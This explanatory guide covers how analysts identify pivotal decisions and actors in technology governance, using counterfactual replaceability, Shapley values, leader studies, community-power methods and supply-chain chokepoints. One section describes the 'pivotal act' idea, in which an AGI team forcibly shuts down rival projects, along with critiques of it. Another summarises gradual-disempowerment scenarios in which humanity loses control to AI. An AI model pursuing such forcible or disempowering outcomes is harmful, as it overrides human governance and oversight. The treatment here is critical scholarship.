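# How to Identify Pivotal Decisions and Actors in Technology Governance

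## What makes an actor or a decision pivotal

Technology governance means steering how people develop, sell and use a technology, through laws, standards, company policies, treaties and informal norms. Many people take part, and most of their choices change little. A few choices may settle matters for decades, such as which plug a country adopts for charging electric cars, or whether two rival governments agree to inspections while both still want them. Identifying pivotal decisions and actors means finding those few choices, and the people or bodies who will make them, early enough to prepare.

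Identifying pivotal actors and decisions matters because money and access are scarce. A foundation can fund only so many projects, and an outside expert who wants to advise a minister may get a single meeting. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) observed that choosing which research to fund is easy for someone who gives most subjects no weight, but becomes harder and more important for someone who thinks that many of them might matter.

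### Five terms from AI governance

The most explicit attempt to distinguish pivotal decisions from ordinary ones comes from the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. His survey of terminology for the Institute for Law & AI, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), defines a set of related terms: key actor, key decision, lever, pathway to influence and critical moment. He wrote the definitions with advanced AI in mind, but their structure does not depend on AI, so they could also be applied to a country that is about to build a public network of chargers for electric cars.

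Maas defines a key actor as one whose key decisions will have a significant impact on the outcome, either directly (first-order) or by strongly affecting the decisions of others (second-order). The transport ministry is a first-order key actor because it decides which plug every public charger must have. The country's largest carmaker may be a second-order key actor, even if it owns no chargers, because the ministry may copy whatever socket the firm builds into its cars.

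A key decision is a choice, or a series of choices, in which a key actor uses its levers in ways that are hard to reverse and directly affect whether things turn out well. Setting the plug standard is a key decision. Once half a million cars have the matching socket, changing the standard means replacing hardware that owners have already paid for. *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), Maas's companion review of the research literature, gives as examples whether to deploy a particular system and how much to invest in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

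Levers are the tools a key actor has for shaping the outcome, the background conditions of the problem, or the choices of other key actors. The ministry issues the licence required to run a public charger, and it can reserve a subsidy for operators who use the approved plug. Other parties have pathways to influence, which are ways to persuade, induce or require a key actor to decide one way. A motorists' association has no licensing power, but it can test the plugs through a winter, find that one of them jams in frost, and get the results to the minister.

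The association should act quickly, because its evidence will be most useful before the ministry publishes its first large tender. That period is a critical moment, a time of high leverage when actors make high-impact decisions based on whatever knowledge and advice are available. Maas adds that such a moment can come long before any public crisis, if an early choice locks in what follows. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, similarly described much of the field's work as preparation for a "constitutional moment", an opportunity to create long-lasting institutions that shape later decisions.

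### What the definitions test for

Maas's terms combine three criteria: how much a choice affects the outcome, whether it does so directly or through other people's choices, and how hard it is to undo. A pivotal decision must have a large effect and be hard to reverse. If the ministry also caps the price of electricity at public chargers, the cap could affect car sales more than the choice of plug does, but it isn't pivotal because the ministry can change it next spring. Putting a charger in the wrong car park is hard to undo because its concrete base is hard to move, but that choice isn't pivotal either, because the network works well with one badly placed charger.

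Difficulty of reversal belongs in the test because attention is scarce. When a choice is easy to undo, its makers can wait, see what happens and correct it, so advance scrutiny buys little. When it is hard to undo, most of the useful thinking has to come first. (How to measure that difficulty, in money, time and chance of success, is a problem in its own right.)

Unlike the other criteria, the distinction between direct and indirect influence does not rule out any actor, but it helps analysts decide where to look. An analyst who studies only the ministry will describe the formal decision accurately but miss the carmaker that in effect made it.

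### Research as preparation for other people's decisions

The idea behind this scheme is older than Maas's vocabulary. In his 2020 essay, Dafoe proposed a two-stage asset-decision model of how research can have the most positive impact. In this model, research produces assets that help people further down the causal chain make high-impact decisions well. He listed these people as AI researchers, activists, public intellectuals, chief executives, generals, diplomats and heads of state. An asset can be a technical solution, a strategic insight, a shared perception of a risk, or a competent adviser with the authority and connections to be heard.

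Maas's scheme has the same structure and also uses the word "asset", for the resources that outsiders bring to their pathways. He describes in more detail who decides, with what tools, and whether they can reverse the decision, whereas Dafoe left readers to judge what counts as "impactful".

In his version, Dafoe warns that people can learn only so much in advance. He put perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research in assets other than written answers, such as trained people, networks and credibility. That is his own rough estimate, and he was building the field at the time. He based it on the argument that written answers suit well-defined problems, like finding a vaccine, and that the international control of AI is nothing like that. He predicted that any blueprint drafted many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail".

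Dafoe's evidence was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and their political consequences in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard to see early that the world would need some form of global control. When the attempt came, in 1945 and 1946, its course depended on particular people. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, relied on the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, nearly scuttled it. Bernard Baruch, the financier who took it to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly, in Dafoe's judgement. The kind of decision was foreseeable three decades ahead, but the decisive people were not. One case cannot show how general that pattern is, but it explains why Dafoe wanted experts who could adapt to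 the particulars and who had trusted access to those with power "in the room".

Dafoe later acted on the same reasoning. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he had been informally advising Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and joined the company because an insider better understands which decisions its leaders face and can advise more of those leaders.

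### Repairing the definitions

Maas's definitions need some revision before an analyst can apply them, most obviously because they are circular. A key actor is one whose key decisions have significant impact, and a key decision is a choice by a key actor. An analyst therefore cannot find out whether the carmaker is a key actor by examining its key decisions, because its choices count as key decisions only if it is already a key actor.

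A pivotal actor is a person or body whose decisions, pivotal or not, strongly shape the outcome, directly or through other actors. A pivotal decision is a choice by such an actor that strongly affects the outcome and is hard to reverse. A body can therefore be a pivotal actor without facing a pivotal decision. For example, a funding agency that sets a large research budget afresh every year can always correct last year's mistake. Calling the agency pivotal still seems right, because it deserves attention even though no single budget does.

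"Significant" is less precise, since Maas sets no threshold for it. His list of potential key actors in *Advanced AI Governance* ranges from OpenAI to ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, to the film industry. The film industry has some claim to inclusion, since the same review cites work on how *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, helped to motivate Cold War arms control efforts. But a list of everyone with some influence is of little help to an expert who has only one meeting. Maas presents the list as an overview and concedes that each actor's importance differs hugely between worldviews.

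A numerical cut-off would not settle which decisions are pivotal, because people disagree about the outcome itself. Maas calls the notion of "beneficial" AI outcomes "often undertheorized". An analyst can name the outcome first and then compare candidates against each other, since a decision is pivotal only with respect to a particular outcome. The plug standard for electric cars, for example, may be the most important decision for drivers' convenience but a minor one for national emissions.

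The word "directly" causes the most trouble, because a key decision has to affect outcomes directly, while a second-order key actor affects them only by influencing others. Under these definitions, the carmaker is a key actor because of its key decisions, but its choice of socket cannot be a key decision because it works through the ministry. In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Maas partly fixes this by adding that many upstream decisions also count, such as whether to initiate risky capabilities. The companion review gives the same definition without the addition.

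A workable reading counts an upstream decision as pivotal only when an analyst can trace its effect to the outcome. For the carmaker, that means showing that it chose the socket, that the ministry followed, and that the ministry would otherwise have chosen differently. Without a condition like this, analysts could trace influence back indefinitely, and even the engineer's old physics teacher would count as a pivotal actor. The condition will exclude some real influences that leave little evidence, such as a slow change in what officials regard as respectable.

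The two texts also differ over pathways. *Concepts* limits them to actors who are not key actors, while the review assigns them to actors who "may not themselves be key actors". The review's looser wording is better because key actors often lobby one another, and an outsider who sways the ministry differs only in degree from a second-order key actor who "strongly" affects it.

Some harms have no identifiable pivotal actor. Dafoe's example is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change. It is hard to point to one person or group who could have averted these by acting differently. He called such dangers structural risks, in contrast to misuse and accidents, where somebody close to the harm could have prevented it. An analyst who looks for a pivotal actor in a structural problem will probably still name one, because the method is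 designed to produce a name. The analysis therefore has to allow from the start that there may be no pivotal actor.

### Other meanings of "pivotal"

In the study of voting, a voter is pivotal when changing that one vote would change the result. If a committee of five splits three to two, each member of the majority is pivotal. Power indices can measure this property because it depends on the voting rule and how the others vote. It doesn't depend on the stakes, so even a trivial vote can have a pivotal voter. In the governance sense, however, an adviser with no vote can be a pivotal actor.

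Historians identify turning points after the outcome is known, and these can be events nobody chose, such as an epidemic or a failed harvest. Governance analysts want to identify choices while the people making them can still choose otherwise.

The third related concept, and the easiest to confuse with a pivotal decision, is the "pivotal act" of AI safety writing. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch describes it as a single, large act that changes the world enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. In the standard scenario, one team builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's, makes sure it is safe, and uses it to shut down every other AGI project by force, though not necessarily by violence. *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, an earlier taxonomy by Maas, lists this as "Pivotal Engineering",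 one of fifteen approaches.

People who think in terms of pivotal acts start from a bleak premise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Pivotal acts means something specific*, one contributor described it roughly as the view that AGI destroys the world by default, that deliberate actions could prevent this, and that no smooth process leads from the present to a good future without some major action along the way. Another contributor doubted that searching for such an act makes the problem any easier, and challenged the others to name one from the past three billion years.

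Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, argued that the case for a forcible shutdown is flawed and that planning one harms the institutions that adopt the plan, even if no one carries it out. An FAQ page, *What are "pivotal acts"?*, summarises the harm as distrust, more conflict and a faster race. A laboratory known to be planning the forced closure of its rivals gives them a reason to hurry and to hide their work. Critch proposes reaching the same safer path through many acts by many people and institutions. He grants that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may still be more feasible, with less extreme risk-taking.

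The dispute depends on whether anyone can describe a sufficient plan made up only of steps that people would accept. According to a commenter's paraphrase under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks pivotal acts lie outside the range of policies the public would now consider. By the same account, he denies that an "AI immune system", one of Critch's own examples, falls inside that range. This second-hand paraphrase is not enough to settle the question.

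A pivotal act is a plan, whereas calling a decision pivotal describes the situation someone faces and does not advise them to decide alone. If a decision is hard to reverse, that is, if anything, a reason for more people to check it first. Maas himself, in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, professed less affinity for approaches that may recommend far-reaching, hard-to-reverse action on limited information. Critch's alternative is harder to analyze, though, because if safety comes from a hundred modest acts by different institutions, each may be too small to count as pivotal, and an analyst searching for single large choices would miss the whole process. In that case, the better candidates may be earlier decisions by whoever can bring the institutions together.

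## Estimating how much a decision changes the outcome

A pivotal decision is one that strongly affects the outcome, so an analyst has to estimate the size of a decision's effect before calling it pivotal. This effect is the counterfactual difference, meaning the outcome with the decision minus the outcome expected without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because the decision goes only one way.

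### Outcome, horizon and baseline

The analyst starts by naming one outcome, a date by which to judge it, and what would happen otherwise.

The outcome should be specific enough that two people with the same facts would agree on whether it happened. "AI goes badly" is too vague, but "an attack that kills more than a hundred people, carried out with help from a published AI model" is specific enough. The outcome also needs a date, because a decision's effects can grow or fade over time. A national standard for car-charging plugs makes little difference to drivers in its first year, when few own an electric car, but it makes a large difference in its fifteenth.

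The baseline for estimating a decision's effect is a forecast of what everyone else would do without it. Analysts often mistakenly use the present instead, though conditions would change anyway. For example, if a transport ministry sets no charging-plug standard, carmakers may still settle on one plug within a few years, or two incompatible networks may grow up side by side. The ministry's choice matters little in the first case and a lot in the second.

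A decision is pivotal only for a particular outcome, so changing the outcome changes the list of pivotal decisions. The contract for motorway chargers would rank high if the outcome were the ease of long car journeys in 2040, but the closing date for coal-fired power stations would take its place if the outcome were national emissions. The same decision can also improve one outcome and worsen another. Publishing a powerful AI model may raise the risk of misuse over five years while stopping a handful of firms from dominating the market over the same period. Two analysts who don't specify the outcome can therefore argue about whether publication is pivotal while agreeing on all the facts.

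### A developer, a rival and a published model

Suppose Developer A has trained a capable AI model and is deciding whether to publish its weights, the files that let anyone run it. It cannot recall the weights once other people have copies. Suppose also that the chance of a defined harm within five years is 6% if anyone publishes a model of this kind and 2% if nobody does.

The naive estimate of how much Developer A's publication raises the chance of harm is 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points, which assumes that nobody else will publish. Suppose that a rival with a similar model will publish anyway with probability 0.7. If Developer A holds back, the chance of harm is then 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 2% = 4.8%, so Developer A's publication raises it by only 6 − 4.8 = 1.2 points.

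A decision's replaceability, r, is the chance that someone else would have brought about the same result anyway. In this simple setting, the counterfactual difference is (1 − r) times the naive difference, so a replaceability of 0.7 leaves 30% of the naive difference.

| Chance that the rival publishes | Chance of harm if Developer A holds back | Difference made by Developer A's publication |
|---|---|---|
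| 0 | 2.0% | 4.0 points |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 2.0 points |
| 0.7 | 4.8% | 1.2 points |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 0.4 points |
| 1 | 6.0% | 0 |

An analyst who is unsure whether r is 0.5 or 0.9 is therefore unsure by a factor of five about how much the decision matters, even if they know the exact harm. Replacement can also be likely when each individual rival is unlikely to publish. If ten rivals each had an independent 20% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one would publish would be 89%, and Developer A's publication would change the risk by only about 0.4 points.

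The formula depends on some assumptions that an analyst should check each time. One is that a second published model adds no risk. If two published models raised the chance of harm to 7%, Developer A's publication would matter even when the rival also published, and the difference would be 1.9 points instead of 1.2. Another is that the rival's decision doesn't depend on Developer A's. If Developer A's restraint would persuade the rival to hold back too, r should be the chance that the rival publishes given that Developer A does not, which would be lower.

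Timing is easier to overlook. A decision changes the outcome more if someone else would have made it only later. Suppose that if the rival publishes, it does so two years after Developer A could have, and that the extra 4 points of risk build up evenly over the five years, at 0.8 a year. Holding back then avoids 1.6 points even if the rival eventually publishes. The difference becomes 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1.6, or about 2.3 points, nearly double the original answer.

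### When each actor alone would be enough

If the rival is certain to publish, Developer A's decision makes no difference to the outcome, and the same is true of the rival's decision if Developer A is certain to publish. Each firm can then truthfully claim that its own choice changed nothing, even though together they raised the chance of harm by 4 percentage points. This is called overdetermination, where each of several actors would be enough to cause the result, so no single actor's choice changes it.

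In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such joint results. Each actor's share is the average of what it adds when its turn comes, taken over every possible order of the actors. Here, Developer A and its rival can publish in two orders. Whichever firm publishes first adds 4 points and the other adds none, so each averages 2 points, and the shares sum to the 4 points that the firms caused together.

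Which of these numbers to use depends on who is asking. An adviser who can reach only Developer A should use zero, because persuading that firm alone would change nothing. A regulator who can bind both firms should use 4. The Shapley value of 2 suits a commission that has to divide responsibility afterwards, but it would mislead the adviser, who might use their only meeting on a firm whose restraint has no effect by itself. The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a participant. If a third firm that is certain to publish is added, Developer A's share falls to 1.3 points, even though Developer A has done nothing different.

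Counterfactual differences can overstate responsibility as well as understate it. Suppose the harm can occur only if both firms publish their components. Either firm could then prevent the whole 4 points by not publishing, so each has a counterfactual difference of 4. These add up to 8, twice the harm at stake, while the Shapley value is again 2 each. An analyst therefore should not treat the sum of the counterfactual differences of separate decisions as the amount of risk that good decisions could remove.

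### What simultaneous discovery shows about replaceability

The 0.7 in the invented case was arbitrary, but in a real case the analyst has to estimate this number. The history of science offers the closest thing to a record of replacement, because two people sometimes make the same discovery independently. If one of them had died young, the other would still have made it.

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. The paper concludes that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, although nobody can know it in advance. For example, according to the essay *Progression of the Inevitable*, a history of Edison's lamp names 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before he did.

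But a list of independent repeat discoveries is not enough to estimate how likely a discovery was. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such repeats were far more common than scientists liked to admit. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he pointed out that historians usually know which scientists made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Nobody can therefore say how many competent people must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton was arguing against funders who wanted to avoid "wasteful duplication" by paying only one team per problem. He warned that with fewer teams, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval".

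Merton also refused to choose between the view that geniuses cause scientific advances and the view that they are dispensable. He described a genius as equivalent to a considerable number of less talented scientists, who would between them eventually make the same discoveries. A genius is then replaceable over fifty years but much harder to replace over five, which is another reason to fix the time horizon before estimating r. He added that scientists often overlook a finding when it is first published, and that a second, independent announcement makes them more likely to take it up. A second published AI model could likewise do some additional harm simply because more people would come across it.

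In an earlier paper, from 1961, Merton had gone further and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiple and that the ones made only once need explaining, according to the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*. Part of the evidence was that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. The hypothesis is very hard to refute, because any discovery made only once can be counted as one that others would have made if the discoverer had not got there first.

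More recent work has replaced hand-made lists with citation data. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles using the disruption index, a score that is high when later papers cite an article without also citing the work it built on. They selected 12,564 highly cited and disruptive papers and treated those that displaced the same earlier paper as versions of one breakthrough. In 1953, for example, Watson and Crick's paper on the double helix and a paper by Franklin and Gosling both displaced Pauling and Corey's mistaken three-stranded model of DNA.

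Li and colleagues found that breakthroughs do come in multiples, but not in the pattern Merton's model predicted. Merton treated repeat discoveries as independent rare events, which would make very large groups of them almost unknown. The data had a long tail, with a few problems attracting far more solutions than chance would allow. If replaceability varies this much from problem to problem, an average value of r is a poor guide to any particular case.

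Their conclusion that breakthroughs are inevitable is less secure, because their sample includes only problems that somebody solved, which is the gap Merton identified. Two papers that displace the same earlier paper are also not necessarily independent. Watson, for example, had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's laboratory before he and Crick settled on their model. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, showed that when two papers share a breakthrough and one cites the other, that single citation can move the disruption index from its maximum to its minimum. A search limited to high scores would miss such pairs. The count of multiples therefore probably includes some false cases and misses some real ones, and the net error is unknown.

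In Developer A's case, the evidence from science gives reason to expect that another firm will soon have a comparable model. But to replace Developer A, that firm must also be willing to publish the model, and the evidence is much weaker on that point. Merton's scientists hurried to publish because being first won them recognition, whereas a company may prefer to keep its weights private and sell access.

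### National leaders who died in office

Willingness may vary with the person in charge. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) tested whether a country's leader affects its economic growth, using data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Comparing growth under different leaders would be misleading, because booms and recessions affect who stays in power. They therefore looked at leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of these deaths doesn't depend on the economy. Of the 105 leaders who died in office, they excluded 28 who were assassinated. They had usable growth data for 57 of the remaining 77.

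For each death they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. They tested whether growth shifted by more than it ordinarily does in the same country, in either direction, because a bad leader's death may help growth and a good one's may hurt it. The average change was almost exactly zero. They measured the size of the shifts with a ratio, J, which should be close to 1 if leaders make no difference. J was 1.31, meaning that the shifts around these deaths had a variance 31% larger than usual. If leaders made no difference, a ratio that high would turn up by chance about 6% of the time. In a second test, which compared ranks and assumed less about how growth behaves, the corresponding probability was 2%.

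The size of the effect can be calculated from J by assuming that a leader's quality adds to growth and that successors resemble the leaders they replace no more than random draws would. The extra variance then comes from the gap in quality between the dead leader and the successor, and the effect of one standard deviation of leader quality is the square root of (J − 1) × σ² / T. Here σ is the usual year-to-year variation in growth, 6 percentage points in these countries, and T is five years. The result is about 1.5 points of growth a year, which is very large for an economy. As a check, Jones and Olken moved the comparison back by five or six years, to dates when no leader had died, and the effect disappeared.

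The result depended heavily on the political system. Among 29 autocrats, a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points. Among 22 democratic leaders, J was 1.00 and leaders had no detectable effect. Within the autocracies, the effect appeared only where there were no political parties, and there it was strong. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards, though Jones and Olken caution that any single such case may be a coincidence.

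The finding for democracies is easy to misread as showing that their leaders have no power. The test compares each leader with the next one, so it would also find nothing if a powerful leader gave way to a successor who governed in much the same way. Jones and Olken make this point themselves. The office may matter a great deal while its holder is replaceable, and an analyst needs to know which of the two is under discussion. (With only 22 deaths, the test could also have missed a modest effect.)

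Jones and Olken also found that leaders were pivotal for some outcomes, but found no clear evidence that they were for others. Inflation changed after autocrats died. They found no statistically significant change in trade growth or tariffs, though they had tariff data for only 16 of the deaths. They found no unusual change in armed conflict either, but conflicts are too rare for them to rule one out.

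None of this identifies the particular leaders who matter. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated how much each national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth. They found few statistically significant estimates and concluded that it is difficult to know which leaders are good for growth. The study of deaths in office is therefore a reason to look harder at people who face few constraints, but it doesn't show whether the person currently in the post is exceptional.

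In the invented case, replaceability depends on whether another firm would publish and whether another chief executive of Developer A would have made the same choice. By analogy with the autocrats, the second question deserves more attention if a founder controls the company's votes than if a hired chief executive answers to an independent board. This is a guess extrapolated from countries to companies, so the evidence for it is thin.

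### Outcomes that nobody decides

All these estimates assume that there is a decision to assess, but Dafoe's structural risks, such as the combustion engine's contribution to climate change, may not involve one. One reason he gives is that a technology's effects can be diffuse, uncertain, delayed and hard to write into a contract, so nobody can bargain over them in advance. Competition makes this worse, because developers in a race cut corners on safety. Dafoe argues that the same pressure can erode anything people value that reduces their competitive performance, such as privacy or relative equality.

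*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed version of this worry in AI. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system seizes power and AI capabilities never jump suddenly. It starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If AI does most of the work and generates most of the tax revenue, that reason weakens.

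In this account, every step is a sensible choice by someone. A firm hands purchasing decisions to an AI system because the system makes them faster and better. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to competitors that do not, and those competitors take its place. In the earlier terms, each firm's decision has a replaceability close to 1 and a counterfactual difference close to zero, but their combined effect could be as large as an outcome can be.

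Seen that way, gradual disempowerment is overdetermination with thousands of participants instead of two. It also differs from the case of the two developers because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, changes in the economy, the state and the culture reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and the resulting policies make further replacement easier. Blocking the process in only one of these areas may therefore not work for long.

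A further problem, raised in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), is that individually reasonable delegations can weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and change objectives. Each delegation would fail both parts of the test for a pivotal decision, because it is small and the firm could take the work back next year. Together, though, they could have an enormous effect that is impossible to undo.

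Some accounts do include a decisive moment near the end. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, describes threats that accumulate slowly until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Whoever sets off that event is highly replaceable, and so is not the pivotal actor, because some other trigger would probably do the same once society is that fragile. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI risks, likewise attributes gradual loss of control to many agents rather than a single defining event.

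How likely any of this is remains an open question. Kulveit and colleagues argue from mechanisms and historical parallels, and the broad figures they cite do not yet show this process happening, since labour's share of the American economy has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. Their case rests on the claim that AI, unlike earlier machines, could replace people in nearly all cognitive work. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critical paper from August 2026, observes that scenarios of this kind all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This matters for finding pivotal decisions because, if governments or companies could interrupt that progress, the scenarios leave out the decision of whether to do so by assuming they won't.

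### Rules and joint decisions as candidates

The usual reply to the objection is that the analyst has been looking at decisions that are too small. Nobody chose urban sprawl, but legislatures set fuel taxes, councils wrote planning codes, and ministries decided how many roads to build. A rule that changes what thousands of firms find profitable can make a large counterfactual difference even when no single firm does. So can a decision that several actors take together. When both developers are certain to publish, restraint by one has no effect, but a binding agreement between them makes a difference of 4 points. The agreement is then the candidate decision, and whoever can bring it about is the candidate actor.

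Gradual disempowerment also has candidates of this kind. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI systems' ownership of assets, and progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue. They also quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed in 2002 that near-term choices might determine whether such a decline became inevitable, even if it took a long time. This supports looking for early decisions about rules instead of a late decision about control.

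The reply works well when one body has authority over everyone who matters. Otherwise, actors outside its authority can replace those it restrains. Suppose a law stops both developers from publishing, but a third firm abroad has a 50% chance of publishing a similar model. The law then lowers the chance of harm from 6% to 4%, half the reduction it seemed to offer. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same problem between states. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to preserve human influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have lost the most influence. The candidate decision therefore has to be international, but at some point an agreement involves so many parties that no one could be said to be deciding on it.

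A rule also creates an incentive to evade it, and that incentive grows with the value the rule sacrifices. This is one reason Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. An estimate of a rule's effect that assumes full compliance makes the same mistake as the naive calculation for Developer A, except that it ignores evasion instead of the rival.

Sometimes even the sign of the effect is uncertain. Taxing AI companies and distributing the money would protect people's incomes, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Whether the tax increases or reduces human influence over thirty years depends on which effect is larger, and there is no past case to measure. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence, and that there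 is no agreement on what success would look like. Without that agreement, the analyst cannot complete the first step of naming an outcome.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling* predicts that much of the work would have to come downstream, in managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people's basic needs are met. Those tasks fall to many agencies over many years, and few of their individual choices would be pivotal. An analyst can still usefully report that no single decision now available would change the outcome much, and name the bodies that would have to act together for a decision to do so.

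## Finding the actors who could matter

To identify the bodies whose decisions matter, alone or together, an analyst first needs a list of candidates. The standard methods for making this list come from a debate among American social scientists in the 1950s and 1960s about who really ran American cities. Each method identifies people the others miss.

### Offices, reputations and past disputes

The positional method starts from formal authority. The analyst lists the offices with legal power over the outcome and writes down who holds them. For the charging plug, that gives the transport minister, the head of the standards agency and the chair of the parliamentary committee that approves the subsidy. The method is quick, other people can check it, and it rarely misses a body whose signature the decision needs. Its weakness is that it treats authority on paper as influence in fact. The carmaker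 whose socket the ministry copies does not appear, while a committee that approves whatever it receives does. (Even a seat with a vote can carry less power than it seems to, depending on the voting rule.)

A person's post can be a poor guide to their influence. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent personalised questionnaires to twelve AI decision-makers in government, universities, business and civil society, all chosen for having considerable power over institutional strategy. Yet a policymaker at an AI research institute reported minimal influence in their own organisation, a senator said he had little influence over the people he worked with, and a public servant in AI policy wrote analysis for senior officials but attended government meetings only as an observer. Twelve self-reports cannot show how common this is. Asking candidates how powerful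 they feel does not solve the problem, because respondents with relatively little power reported much the same sense of empowerment as the others.

In the reputational method, researchers ask insiders about each other. For *Community Power Structure* (1953), the sociologist Floyd Hunter studied Atlanta, which he called "Regional City". He collected more than 175 names from lists of people prominent in business, government, civic groups and high society, and cut them to 40 with the help of 14 judges. He then asked people on the shorter list which ten they would choose to decide on a major project. Most of the 40 were businessmen, and Hunter concluded that a small circle of them settled policy informally and left officials to carry it out.

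This method would find the carmaker, because everyone in the motor trade knows that the ministry listens to it. But critics such as the political scientist Raymond Wolfinger objected that people may report fame or wealth when asked about power. Hunter also assumed that a group of top leaders existed, so his question was bound to produce one. An analyst can reduce both problems by asking about one outcome and requesting an example: who could stop this plug from becoming the standard, and when did they last stop something similar? It also helps to ask each informant who disagrees with them. The senator in the study by Mackenzie and colleagues asks this of every interest group that lobbies him and warns them that he will discount their view if he later discovers a major objection they left out.

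Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, thought that only behaviour could show who had power. For *Who Governs?* (1961), he reconstructed decisions in New Haven on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. For each decision, he identified who had proposed the option the city adopted, who had blocked other people's proposals and whose proposals had failed. Very few people, the mayor among them, had much influence in more than one area. This decisional method gives the best evidence of the three methods because it records what people achieved rather than what others thought of them. In the plug case, an analyst would check whose design won in the ministry's last few choices of standard.

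The decisional method needs a record of disputes, though, and a new technology may not have one. Its results also depend on how far back the analyst looks. Dahl gave New Haven's mayor much of the credit for redevelopment, but G. William Domhoff re-examined the case in *Who Really Rules?* (1978) and argued that business leaders and Yale had shaped the plans before the mayor took them up.

### Issues that never reach a decision

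Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz raised a deeper objection in "Two Faces of Power" (1962). They agreed with Dahl that people exercise power when they win open disputes, but pointed out that people also exercise it by keeping disputes from starting. Suppose the committee advising on charging plugs tests only designs its members already manufacture. A frost-proof plug from a small outside firm would never be considered, so nobody would vote against it, and a study of the committee's votes would find no conflict. Bachrach and Baratz later called such outcomes non-decisions.

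Dahl's supporters replied that nobody can study something that didn't happen. They had a point, because countless issues never reach any agenda, and an analyst who can blame hidden power for all of them can never be proved wrong. The claim that hidden power kept an issue off the agenda becomes testable when the analyst can show that somebody wanted the issue raised and that something specific stopped them.

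One way to find actors who could matter is to compare similar places. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) examined two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana that both had very dirty air. East Chicago passed a pollution-control law in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. Crenson traced the delay largely to U.S. Steel, which dominated Gary's economy and had barely needed to take a public position, because people expected it to object. East Chicago provides a rough baseline for what Gary might otherwise have done, but two cities differ in many ways, so the comparison supports Crenson's explanation without proving it.

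An analyst can also look for evidence in documents, such as clauses that appear in an early draft of a bill but not the next, consultation responses that the final report leaves out, and terms of reference that rule out an option before anyone has studied it. Interviews with people who gave up trying to influence a decision are useful too. The search often turns up unexpected candidates who may never vote on the decision, such as the official who writes the committee's agenda or the engineer who decides which designs qualify for testing.

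### Chokepoints in supply chains

Some actors have power because of where they sit in a network. In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, since each new member gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with authority over a hub can use it to watch the traffic (the panopticon effect) or to cut others off (the chokepoint effect). Their examples include SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging service that banks use for international payments. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 to comply with European Union sanctions, after pressure from the United States.

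To find a chokepoint, the analyst starts with the finished product and works backwards through its inputs. At each step, they ask how many suppliers could replace the current one within the chosen time horizon, and who can give the current supplier orders.

Most developers of advanced AI train their models on chips designed by Nvidia. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures those chips using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML makes. *Advanced AI Governance* lists the German firm Carl Zeiss as a key supplier of ASML's optics, and two Japanese firms as key suppliers of the light-sensitive materials used in chipmaking.

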